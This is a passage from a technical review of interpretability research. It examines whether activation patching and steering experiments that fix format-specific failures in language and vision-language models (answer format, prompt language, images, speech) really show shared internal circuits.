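Their controls replaced the state with zeros or with a random draw from the same layer's activations, but measured how similar the new response was to the old one, not whether it was correct. The random replacement changed the responses more than the swap did, with a median similarity of 0.62 against 0.88. This result is compatible with either explanation, and a smaller disturbance might also have raised accuracy. A more informative control would take the donor state from the same question with the same instruction reworded. If that state helped as much, the contrast between choosing and eliminating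 would not be responsible for the gain.

Gao and colleagues also did not rearrange the options between donor and target, which would have tested directly for a letter preference. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, did this within one format by patching the last token's state between two copies of a question whose correct answers had different letters. They found that one to three middle layers largely determined which letter the model gave. For StateSwap, suppose the correct option is B in the choosing prompt and D in the eliminating prompt. If the swap made D more likely, it would be carrying a letter or list position. If it still helped the model answer B, neither letter nor position could explain the gain.

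Letters and positions need separate tests, because a model may settle on an option before it settles on a letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) shuffled the letters but kept the options in order. Right after the last option, a probe could read the position of the winning option but not its letter, which only became readable near the answer. Patching the information the probe used had a negligible effect right after the last option and a large effect at the token just before the answer. Gao and colleagues' token comes after all the options but before the written reasoning, so its state might contain a position, a letter or both.

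A steering experiment in the same study comes closer to removing the letter. Gao and colleagues added the correct letter to both prompts, subtracted the activations for eliminating from those for choosing, and averaged the difference over 50 questions. Since the letter is the same in both prompts, most of its encoding should cancel. They then steered one layer at a time and ranked the four letters on the medical questions.

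In GLM, steering at strength 2 in layers 25 to 35 gave accuracies of 76% to 79%. Steering the first layer left accuracy at about 74% at every strength, so the unsteered figure is probably close to that. Steering the late layers in the opposite direction lowered accuracy below 74%. Qwen showed no comparable gain. So in GLM, something other than a preferred letter can improve the answers by a few points, but it need not be a strategy. The vector may encode whether a reply fits its instruction, since the correct letter fits a request for correct options but not a request for wrong ones.

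## Facts recalled in one language and missed in another

A model can also state a fact correctly in English but get it wrong in Chinese. Here, the format is the language of the prompt. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts, each written as an unfinished sentence in six languages. The facts cover ten relations, such as a country's main religion or the instrument a musician plays, and the model had to give the answer as its next token. On the held-out half of the data, it completed 61.3% of the English sentences correctly, 46.4% of the French ones and 2.4% of the Chinese ones. At least 58.9% of the test facts were therefore format-specific failures in Chinese. The model also got many of the remaining facts wrong in English.

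### Two places where recall can fail

To see how the answer develops, Lu and colleagues converted the last token's residual vector after each layer into token probabilities. When the model answered a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer usually ranked first around layer 21 of 28, and the Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers.

They propose that the early layers translate the question into a largely English internal form, the middle layers look up the answer with the same components used for English prompts, and the late layers translate the answer back into the question's language. The lookup has two steps. For a question about Thailand's religion, the relation ("religion") first reaches the last token, and attention heads then extract the answer, "Buddhism".

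On this account, the model can fail to find the answer, or it can find the answer in English and fail to translate it. The model failed on 1,877 of the 2,385 prompts in the other five languages. Lu and colleagues count 407 of these failures (21.7%) as translation errors, because the English answer ranked first at layer 21, and the other 78.3% as recall errors.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of layer. By the same criterion, 12% of the failures would be translation errors at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. The English answer also did not rank first at layer 21 in 123 of the 508 correct runs, so the model may not always go through English, or this way of reading its activations may miss the English answer.

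### How the two vectors work

When Lu and colleagues simply asked the model to translate the answers, for example "mammal" into Spanish, it got 56.1% right. The late MLPs did most of the translating in both tasks, but their activations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.5. Lu and colleagues therefore built a translation vector to move the recall runs towards the state of the translation runs:

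Δ = (average activation on translation prompts) − (average activation on recall prompts)

Both averages cover all the relations and languages. The researchers added Δ to the residual stream at the last token in layer 21, which had worked best on a separate validation set.

The recall vector is meant to help the model look up the fact. It is the activation at the last token of prompts that begin with five worked examples, again averaged over all relations and languages. Unlike a function vector, which encodes a single task, it is used for all ten relations. Lu and colleagues injected it at layer 3 at twice its natural size. When they used both vectors, they moved the translation vector to layer 25 and doubled it as well.

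| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| All five | 20.1% | 31.5% | 39.4% | 41.2% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

Together, the vectors corrected at least 40% of the failures in Chinese and 26% across the five languages. (The paper's introduction gives gains of 37.6 points for the weakest language and 19.04 on average, slightly smaller than those in its tables.) Prompting with five worked examples and fine-tuning the model both did better than the vectors. Asking the model to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back did worse, because errors accumulated over the three steps.

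The vectors also improved Llama's results on KLAR, another set of facts, in 11 of the 12 languages tested. Results rose by 36.5 points in Japanese and 29.5 in Chinese but fell in Catalan. In Qwen-2.5-3B, results improved in most languages, but not in Dutch or Vietnamese.

### Why the vectors cannot contain the answer

A patch from a matched English donor would be a much weaker test. Suppose researchers copied the layer 21 state from "The main religion in Thailand is" into the French version of the sentence. The patch would probably carry the concept of Buddhism, which the late layers could then output as "bouddhisme", so the patch would still rescue the model by injecting the answer. This is a realistic possibility because earlier patching work, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that models represent a concept separately from the language it is expressed in.

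The translation and recall vectors are averages that are the same for every question, so they cannot carry the answer to a particular one. The percentages for Chinese imply that the two vectors raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 105 out of 251, which covers too many different facts for one injected answer to explain. The translation and recall prompts also use the same answers, so much of the answers' content should cancel in the subtraction that produces the translation vector.

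Averages can still favour answers that are common in the data. Lu and colleagues addressed this by building the vectors from some of the relations and testing them on the others. The vectors still clearly outperformed the three-step translation method and came close to fine-tuning.

### The language and the kind of answer

The vectors could still have raised accuracy without improving recall, for instance by changing the language in which the model answers. At the last layer, the top-ranked token matched the English answer in 813 of the 1,877 failures. A fragment of the English word counted as a match, so many of these matches may be accidental, but in some cases the model could have recalled the answer and given it in English. In Chinese, the English answer ranked first at layer 21 on about 45 test questions, and the model got all of them wrong. This looks more like a tendency to produce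 the wrong kind of output than difficulty with 45 separate translations.

Vectors of this type can change the output language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) used differences between average activations to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards 32 languages, and scored above 90% for 19 of them. In one example, the model replied in Russian despite an explicit instruction to use English, and the vector made it reply in English.

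Lu and colleagues' results for English prompts also fit this explanation. Adding the translation vector to the recall vector lowered English accuracy from 72.2% to 63.7%, as expected if the translation vector makes English words less likely. The translation vector can't make the model answer in Chinese rather than Korean, because it is an average over both, so the model has to take the language from the prompt.

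The recall vector may instead change the form of the model's answer. The published example prompt lists questions with one-word answers and ends with "A:". A vector averaged over such prompts probably encodes that a short answer comes next. This could raise accuracy because the scoring accepts only an immediate answer, so a model that first writes "a religion called" fails even if it then names the right religion. The vector also raised accuracy by 11 points in English, where there is no language gap to close.

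Even the translation vector seems to have this effect. Lu and colleagues report that the top token at the final position was often nonsense such as "WHAT" before the intervention and a sensible word such as "mammals" afterwards. A model that always names a religion when asked for a religion, or a colour when asked for a colour, will sometimes be right by guessing the most common answer.

The measurements for the two stages do not separate these effects. Averaged over the five languages, the share of correct English answers that the model then translated correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7% with the translation vector, but it also rose to 61.1% with the recall vector, which was meant to repair the earlier stage. The gains in overall accuracy also overlap, since the vectors added 11 and 19 points separately but only 21 together. This could mean that both vectors mainly make the model more likely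 to answer in the expected form, although a vector injected at layer 3 could also improve all the processing that follows.

As a control, Lu and colleagues removed the questions whose answer is spelled the same in English and the target language. The translation vector still raised the rate of correct translation by 16.7 points, compared with 18.3 on all questions, so identical spellings do not explain its effect. Both gains start from a rate of about 49%, which roughly matches the rate from pooling the questions instead of averaging over languages. Lu and colleagues do not report how often the model answered in the wrong language, or what random vectors of the same size would do.

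A better measure would compare the correct answer only with other answers of the same kind in the same language. If the Chinese word for Buddhism already outranked the Chinese words for Islam and Christianity before steering, the model had recalled the fact, and the vector only made it output the answer.

### Evidence for a shared circuit

The best evidence that the vectors restore a shared circuit comes from disabling attention heads. For each relation, Lu and colleagues identified the five heads that mattered most when the model answered correctly in English. Disabling them reduced accuracy on the questions that the model answered correctly in other languages. On the questions where the model had failed to find the English answer, disabling them barely changed the logit of the correct answer or of the model's top prediction. After the recall vector was added, disabling the same heads hurt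 performance on these questions too.

The rescued runs therefore depend on heads that English prompts also use, as the shared-circuit hypothesis predicts. If the rescue improved only the form of the answer, it would not obviously create this dependence. However, these heads might matter for almost any prompt that leads to a sensible answer. Disabling random heads of similar importance would help to rule this out.

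In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) show how much overlap to expect between unrelated tasks. They tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, in English and Chinese on the names task first studied in GPT-2 small. How often each attention head was active had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages, and 0.48 between the English names task and an English past-tense task. The same task in two languages therefore overlaps more than two different tasks in English, but a good deal of that overlap would be expected even between unrelated tasks.

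The heads also had the same functions in both languages, such as detecting the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues found similar circuits in two separately trained models, one trained on English and one on Chinese. Separate models cannot share components, so finding the same procedure in two languages does not establish a shared circuit. That also requires checking that the same heads carry out the procedure, as Zhang and colleagues did in BLOOM.

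For past tenses, a head in Qwen2-0.5B that copies the verb was active in both languages, but another head was frequently active only in English, where the verb needs an ending that Chinese does not have. All of these were grammatical tasks that the models could mostly do, so the results show which components the languages share, but not why a model would miss a fact in one language.

### Missing knowledge or failed access

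Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap*, argue that models have the missing facts but fail to access them. They studied two-step questions, such as what the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship is. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. Across 100 questions, the researchers found many important neurons shared by several languages, including some that respond to the United States in any language. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Italian run, one of these heads attended to information about Canada instead of the United States.

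They corrected the Italian answer by amplifying the "America" neurons tenfold and suppressing the "Canada" neurons. The Italian run must have been able to get from the country to its capital, because the intervention did not supply "Washington". But the intervention did supply the country, which the model had apparently failed to recall, so it can't show that the model could have retrieved Faris's citizenship from an Italian prompt. The wrong country also doesn't fully explain the original error, since the capital of Canada is Ottawa.

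Sun and colleagues then trained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Japanese and from 15.3% to 18.6% on average over eight languages. Languages with no training examples also improved, which fits a shared mechanism. But training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised the average to 17.6%, about two-thirds of that gain, so much of the benefit did not depend on repairing the heads that supposedly misdirect the model. English accuracy was only 23.0% before training, so most of the failures in other languages were probably not format-specific.

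Models may also never have learned some facts in some languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* that whether a model learns a fact depends mainly on how often it appears in the training data. The model learned some rare facts in other languages with help from their English counterparts, but this transfer was limited and mostly involved relations between named entities.

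Other repairs suggest that recall can fail early or late in the model's processing. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) attributes many errors to the late switch into the target language, and reports improved accuracy from a linear map that bypasses the final layers. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that giving models the subject's English name improved recall across language families and scripts. A name such as "Thailand" does not contain the answer "Buddhism", so the model still had to recall the fact. At least some failures must therefore arise because the model does not connect the subject's non-English name with what it knows.

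### Steering between languages in 2026

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used one vector per language to shift English worked examples towards the language of the question, which improved performance for all combinations of three models and three datasets. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (2026) argues, however, that a single vector towards English cannot suit every input, because changing the language harms some abilities more than others.

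*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) steered in the opposite direction, trying to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions had more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships, so the vectors shifted the model's preferences and did not necessarily correct errors. Manev built the vectors in three ways for each language. On new questions, steering brought the English answers closer to the target language's answers in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, a Spanish case, the distance grew slightly, from 0.423 to 0.433. Asking the model to adopt the perspective of someone from the target culture worked better overall than steering.

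The best layer and strength differed between languages, and Manev had to search all 48 layers at 15 strengths to find them. Success also depends on how the vector is built. In *CLaS-Bench*, vectors taken from probes scored 95.7% when steering towards English but only 9.0% towards Greek. As with prompt templates, a failed attempt to steer between two languages is therefore weak evidence that the model uses distinct circuits for them.

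## The same task posed as text and as an image

Vision-language models often do worse on a problem when it is posed as an image rather than as text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that three of these models use for text and for images. They found little overlap, yet they raised accuracy on images by moving activations within the image run itself.

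A vision-language model adds a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder turns patches of an image into vectors, and an adapter converts these into a form the language model can process. Each vector then occupies a position in the residual stream, as a text token does.

### Five tasks in two formats

The models were Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each task had a text version and an image version. In the counting task, the model read a list of seven objects or saw a picture of objects, and had to say how many were of a given type. The other tasks were to work out a calculation, give the colour of one of four objects in a row, recall a fact about a named or pictured person or landmark, and judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral.

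Gemma counted correctly in 89.3% of the lists and 73.4% of the pictures, and Qwen in 79.3% and 70.9%. Pixtral did better on the pictures, counting correctly in 66.1% of them and 49.3% of the lists.

These averages do not show which problems fail only as images, and the two versions did not always contain the same problems. Factual recall used 1,265 images but only 416 to 454 names, because each name had to fit a fixed number of tokens. Part of the gap in factual recall may come from the two versions covering different people and landmarks.

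### Finding and comparing the circuits

Nikankin and colleagues divided each prompt into three groups of positions. The data positions hold the image or the text that replaces it, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last one, where the model produces its answer.

They scored each attention head and MLP neuron by how much the first output token changed when they patched in that component's activation from a prompt with a different answer. The circuit was the smallest set of high-scoring components with faithfulness above 80%. They found the circuits on three-quarters of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

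They then calculated the same overlap ratio as Naganna and colleagues for each group of positions separately, and rescaled it so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0% and identical circuits score 100%. The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the query positions and 38% at the generation position.

Differences in circuit size lower these overlap figures. The image circuit was larger in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. For colour ordering in Qwen, the text circuit contained 2% of the model's components and the image circuit 8%. Even if the image circuit had included the entire text circuit, the unscaled overlap would have been 2/8, or 25%.

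### Swapping parts of the circuits

To test whether two different sets of components can do the same job, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the query part of the text circuit with that of the image circuit and measured how faithful the hybrid was on text prompts. They did the same in the other direction and averaged the results. This swap changes which components remain active but copies no activations between runs, so it doesn't test whether the activations are interchangeable.

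Swapping the query or generation parts had little effect on faithfulness, but swapping the data parts lowered it to the level of randomly chosen components. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models process images and text differently at first, then handle the question and produce the answer using components that are mostly different but functionally equivalent.

The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on what the swapped parts have in common. If the query parts had the same sizes as the circuits in the colour example, 2% and 8%, a 12% overlap would mean the image part contained about half of the text part. The hybrid might then work on text because it kept the most important text components. Researchers could check this by removing the shared components from both parts before swapping.

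### Back-patching

Nikankin and colleagues next investigated why images are harder. For each image position, they found the most similar activation among the data positions of the matching text prompt, then averaged these similarities over the image. The average rose with depth, so the image activations gradually became more like the text activations.

By then it may be too late for the rest of the prompt to use them. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that models store general information about an image at the question's positions. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) found that general features reach the question in the lower layers, details of the relevant objects follow in the middle layers, and the combined information moves to the last position in the higher layers.

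Back-patching makes the later image activations available earlier. For counting in Gemma, the best version worked like this:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and save the activations at every image position in layers 35, 36 and 37.
2. Run the same prompt again, and put the saved activations into the same positions in layers 4, 5 and 6.
3. Let the remaining layers compute from these values and produce an answer.

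The donor and the target are therefore the same image prompt, and no text run contributes an answer. When the model fails on that prompt, the donor run is also a failure.

The gains varied widely between tasks. The table compares them with the original gap (text accuracy minus image accuracy), in percentage points.

| Task | Qwen gap | Qwen gain | Pixtral gap | Pixtral gain | Gemma gap | Gemma gain |
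|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | 4.2 | −16.8 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Colour ordering | 12.6 | 0.6 | −3.2 | 4.0 | 30.1 | 1.5 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 0.3 | 38.4 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 1.8 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 2.1 | 28.6 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The gap between text and images on arithmetic was 31.6 points in Qwen, 3.0 in Pixtral and 11.5 in Gemma. Back-patching raised scores by an average of 4.6 points over all five tasks, which implies a gain of about 8 points for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues report that it closed 32% of the gap overall. Arithmetic and sentiment account for more than two-thirds of the total gain, while back-patching closed only 5% to 13% of the gap in factual recall.

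A partial rescue can therefore occur even when the two formats use largely different circuits. Back-patching only requires the components that read from the image positions to make better use of the later activations than of the earlier ones, so the image run need not contain the text circuit. If Nikankin and colleagues had reported the rescue without comparing the circuits, readers could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a shared circuit.

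### How much of the gain is due to the search

Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of source layer, destination layer and window size, and reported the best one for each model and task. The search they describe would include 585 combinations for a 28-layer model such as Qwen. Some of the best layer pairs, such as layer 11 to layer 7 in Qwen, are outside the range they describe, so they probably searched more combinations than that.

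Suppose a useless patch corrects, on average, 5% of the answers on 383 counting images and spoils another 5%. The net change would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of several hundred such patches could easily appear to add three or four points by chance. Chance could explain many of the smaller gains in the table, but not Pixtral's 17.8-point gain on sentiment.

A larger test is more convincing. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, back-patching raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.2% in Qwen, from 62.2% to 66.2% in Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% in Gemma. Random changes of the same kind would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so selection alone is unlikely to explain these gains.

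### Whether back-patching helps text as much

Back-patching also runs the activations through some layers twice, and this extra computation might help in any format. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts too. The gain was smaller for text than for images in roughly 79% of cases. Factual recall was an exception in Qwen and Gemma, where the gain was larger for text in more than half of the settings.

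This control is biased in favour of images, because the models had little room to improve on text in the tasks where images gained most. Qwen already solved 99.2% of the calculations when they were typed and Gemma solved 99.0%, so back-patching could add at most one percentage point. All three models scored above 97% on the text version of the sentiment task.

Moving activations between layers may also disrupt text more than images. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied activations from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma-3B into layers 15–17. The resulting change in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), averaged 0.20 for image positions and 34.23 for text positions. Comparing how much each format gains from patching could therefore favour images simply because the patch did more damage to text.

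When Nikankin and colleagues back-patched up to ten times in a row, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one combination of model and task. The extra computation from more passes through the same layers is evidently not enough to help, although Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the repeated patches may also have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

Pixtral's results raise a different doubt about the explanation. Before back-patching, Pixtral was already more accurate on colour ordering with images than with text, yet it gained more from back-patching on this task than the other two models. Closer alignment with text may still have helped, but the gain can't come only from removing a disadvantage relative to text.

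### Whether the later activations already hold the answer

Since the donor is the failing run, answer injection would require that run to have found the right answer at the image positions and then failed to use it. The prompt order limits how often this can happen, because the question comes after the image and activations at the image positions can't depend on the question.

In the counting task, the later activations could contain the number of trees and the number of cups, but not which of the two the question is about. In colour ordering, they could contain a list of colours, but not that the question asks for the third. The model still has to select the answer after the patch.

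For arithmetic and sentiment, the picture alone determines the answer. An image of "10 × 46" contains everything needed to compute 460, and a scene can be recognisably sad before any question is asked. These tasks also have the largest average gains, about 8 points each, against 1.5 to 2.8 for the others. Back-patching could therefore plausibly be injecting the answer from the run's own later layers on the tasks where it works best.

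Factual recall fits this pattern less well. A picture of an athlete usually determines the sport, but back-patching hardly helped. The model may not look up the sport at the image positions, or it may not recognise the athlete at all, in which case no later activation contains the missing information.

Asking a different question about the same picture would help separate these explanations. If back-patching also made the model better at naming the second number in "10 × 46", the later activations would have to contain a clearer reading of the digits, not just the product. If it helped only with the product, injection would be more likely. Even then, the model would have worked out the answer from the image by itself, unlike a model that receives it from a successful text run.

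### Patching from a text model into an image run

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) took activations from text directly. They studied three LLaVA models, each built by adding vision to an existing language model, and used each one's original language model as the donor. The questions were about something shown in an image, such as which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. They kept only questions where the vision model correctly identified what the image showed.

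In the language models, early MLPs at the positions of the name were important for recalling the fact. The LLaVA models did not rely on these early MLPs when given an image. Probes at the question's positions could not reliably identify the pictured object until the middle or late layers, after the early MLPs had run.

For each pair of models, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that the vision model got wrong and its language model got right. They copied the early MLP outputs for the name from the text run into the image run. Because the image run has no matching positions, they used gradients to choose where to insert the outputs. This corrected 35% of the failures on average. Inserting the outputs at random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

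The comparison does not rule out answer injection, because the correct answer helped select the patch, as it did in Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments on step-by-step reasoning. The method chose the position that most favoured the language model's answer over the vision model's whenever the answers' first tokens differed, and the language model was always right on these questions.

The copied activations may also contain the answer, even though they come from early layers. Venhoff and colleagues describe these MLPs as the place where a language model retrieves facts about a name, so the MLP outputs for "Perito Moreno Glacier" could already include "Argentina". To test this, one could copy activations from donors with the same answer, such as another landmark in Argentina, and from donors with a different answer, such as a landmark in Chile.

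Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on early MLPs as well as later layers for both names and images, so they seemed to handle the two formats alike. This does not necessarily contradict the low overlap that Nikankin and colleagues found in Gemma, because Venhoff and colleagues compared whole MLP and attention blocks, and two formats can use different neurons within the same block.

Gemma also had no gap in this experiment, getting 40% of the facts right in both formats, whereas Nikankin and colleagues measured a gap of 14.2 points. Venhoff and colleagues discarded images that the model misidentified, so some of the failures in Nikankin and colleagues' study may have been failures to recognise the person or landmark, which no recall circuit, shared or separate, could repair.

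### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has mostly compared the formats without copying a text run's activations into an image or speech run. Shanbhag and colleagues came close by replacing a few image vectors with the most similar text embeddings from the image's caption. The model attended more to those positions, but they did not measure whether its answers improved.

The explanation that image information arrives too late may also apply to some tasks more than others. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two routes for visual information in three models, and the dominant route depends on the task and the data. Back-patching could therefore help on one task but do little on another in the same model.

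Speech produces similar failures. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports lower accuracy on spoken questions than on matched written ones in all four models it covers. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) examined factual recall in SpiritLM, which accepts both text and speech. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored one model component at a time from an undisturbed run in the same format. Restoration had strong effects around the subject in text, but its effects in speech were much weaker and more diffuse.

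Weak effects could mean that speech uses the text mechanism less, but Modica and colleagues acknowledge that they could also come from imperfect matching between sounds and words. Their method of matching each stretch of speech to a written word would also allow a direct test. Researchers could copy the activations for a written name into the positions where the same name is spoken, and compare the result with that of a same-answer donor.

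*Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields* (2026) addresses a format-specific failure. After a text-only update teaches a model a new fact, the model may give the fact when someone types the question but not when someone asks it aloud. The repair edits one internal state while the model processes the spoken question. It uses no transcript, so it cannot copy the answer from a typed run of that question. However, the edit could still encode the fact itself rather than restore the model's access to it.

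## What successful and failed rescues show about shared circuits

The rescues so far differ in what researchers moved between runs, how late they intervened and which controls they ran. In the table, recovery means the share of failures that the intervention corrected, unless an entry gives another measure.

| Study and failing format | What moved, and where | Relative to answer onset | Recovery | Controls |
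|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naganna and colleagues, equations | Selected MLP neurons at the last token, layers 16–31 of 32 | Mostly after | 80–85% of multiplications, above 97% of additions | Random neurons |
| Shan, letters and numbers | Difference between two operations at the last token, layers 20–21 of 28 | Just before | No failures to correct; 0.55 of a full change of operation | Wrong operations, random vectors, patches that change nothing, second data split |
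| Nadaf, bare prompts | Averaged task vector at the best layer found | Unclear | Roughly 60% for capital cities | Averaged donors, vectors from the same template |
| Sandoval, Q&A template | Attention output of layer 10 of 32 | Probably before | One pair of numbers out of one | Even-numbered against odd-numbered heads |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues, direct answers | One state from a chain of thought, into the last token of the prompt | Before and after | At least 78% from the best location | Random vectors, only in place of successful patches |
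| He and colleagues, direct answers | One feature at the first step of generation | Before the model writes any steps | At least 65% | Same feature for every problem |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas, direct answers | A direction for each question, layer 29 of 32 | Depends on the task | 64% of questions that also failed with a chain of thought | Failed states, averages over a task |
| Senthil Kumar, thinking on or off | Copies of identical activations across the prompt | Before the model writes anything | 41% and 23% per patch | No repeat of the unpatched run |
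| Gao and colleagues, choosing or eliminating | State at an added token, over a range of layers | Before the written reasoning | 3–17% net | Zeros and random states, not scored for accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues, other languages | Two averaged vectors at the last token, layers 3 and 25 of 28 | One before, one after | At least 26% | Held-out relations, disabled heads |
| Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, images | The run's own later image activations, into earlier layers | Unclear | 32% of the gap to text | Same patch on text prompts |
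| Venhoff and colleagues, images | Early MLP outputs for a name, from a text model | Unclear | 35% | Random positions, back-patching |

Apart from Sandoval's single pair, Naganna et al. and Mehrafarin et al. report the highest recovery rates. Both results could occur without a shared circuit, the first through answer injection and the second through written-out steps. Interventions that were the same for every problem, and so could not carry a particular problem's answer, corrected roughly 26% to 65% of failures, although the tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison. None of these studies seems to have used same-answer donors. Only Lu et al. disabled components in the rescued runs to test what the rescue depended on.

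### Two early circuits and one output stage

Even if a rescue passes every control for answer injection, it is evidence of shared circuits only in the part of the model after the patch. The toy problem 28+47, which the model solves when it is written as code but answers with 65 when it is written as an equation, can illustrate why.

Suppose the model has two separate early circuits. Circuit A computes whether the units digits produce a carry when the problem is in code, and circuit B does the same for equations. Both write the carry to the same place in the residual stream, where a single output stage, C, adds it to the tens digits.

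- Code: 28 and 47 → A writes a carry of 1 → C computes 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 tens and 5 units → 75.
- Equation: 28 and 47 → B writes a carry of 0 → C computes 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 tens and 5 units → 65.

Copying C's activations from the code run makes the equation run answer 75. But the patch doesn't fix the fault in B, and A has done nothing in the equation run. The patch works because C had already received the right carry in the code run. Heimersheim and Nanda say such a patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, which is not the whole circuit.

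Patching earlier in the model may not solve this problem. Suppose researchers copy A's output instead. A normally writes nothing in the equation run, so the patch adds 1 to B's 0, C reads a carry of 1, and the model answers 75. The rescue comes from a component that the model never uses for equations. Under the distinct-circuits hypothesis, such a patch should have little effect only if the output stages are also separate.

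Copying in the opposite direction doesn't help either. A's output in the equation run contains no carry, so copying it into the code run makes the model answer 65, whether or not equations use A. A removal experiment can distinguish the two cases:

| Intervention | A serves both formats | A serves code, B serves equations |
|---|---|---|
| Copy C from the code run into the failed equation | 75 | 75 |
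| Copy A's output from the code run into the failed equation | 75 | 75 |
| Copy A's output from the failed equation into the code run | 65 | 65 |
| Remove A from equations that the model solves | Equations with a carry fail | Equations stay correct |

Naganna and colleagues ran this kind of removal experiment on late neurons, and Lu and colleagues ran it on the heads that recall facts. The closest evidence for the early stages of arithmetic comes from Mamidanna and colleagues, whose pared-down model still solved most equations but almost no code or word problems. The arithmetic results therefore fit a model with partly separate early routes and a shared late stage at least as well as they fit a model with a single circuit throughout.

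### Dormant pathways

A patch can also work through a route that the model does not normally use in either format. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p* is an activation's component along it, the patched activation is

h′ = h_target + (p_donor − p_target) v.

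Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 in the donor run and −1 in the target run, but no later component reads it. The second controls the output, but it is 0 in both runs. Now take *v* = (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the two. The components along *v* are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41*v*, or (1, 1), to the target's activation:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

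The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither run, and the output changes. A researcher might conclude that *v* carries the relevant information, although the model was not using it. Copying both numbers from the donor would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the names task. They searched for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Copying the entire MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, patching single directions often changed which fact the model gave, while copying the entire MLP activation had a negligible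 effect.

They expect dormant pathways to be common in MLPs that lie between two components of a circuit but aren't part of it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many directions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Some combination of neurons can also push the residual stream in almost any direction.

Patching a full component is less prone to this problem because it uses a combination of values that the donor run produced. In the example with two numbers, (1, 0) is such a combination and (0, 1) is not. Patching the residual stream is also safer than patching an MLP because all the information has to pass through the residual stream. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, patching the whole residual stream at the last token reduced the logit difference by 123.6%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Patching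 a single direction reduced it by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the heads that read this information.

Naganna and colleagues' patch falls between the two types. Each patched neuron's value came from a real code run, but the other neurons in the same layer kept their values from the equation run, so the combination may have been new. Copying the whole MLP activation in the same layers would be a simple check. The intervention by He and colleagues is more open to this concern because they chose a single feature for its effect on the answers.

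This defence of full-component patches is weaker when the two runs are in different formats. Copying all of circuit A's output into the equation run uses only values that A produced, but the rescue still goes through a component that is dormant in equations. A full-component patch is less likely to work through a pathway the model never uses, but it may still work through one the model doesn't use in the failing format.

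### Why a rescue can fail when the circuit is shared

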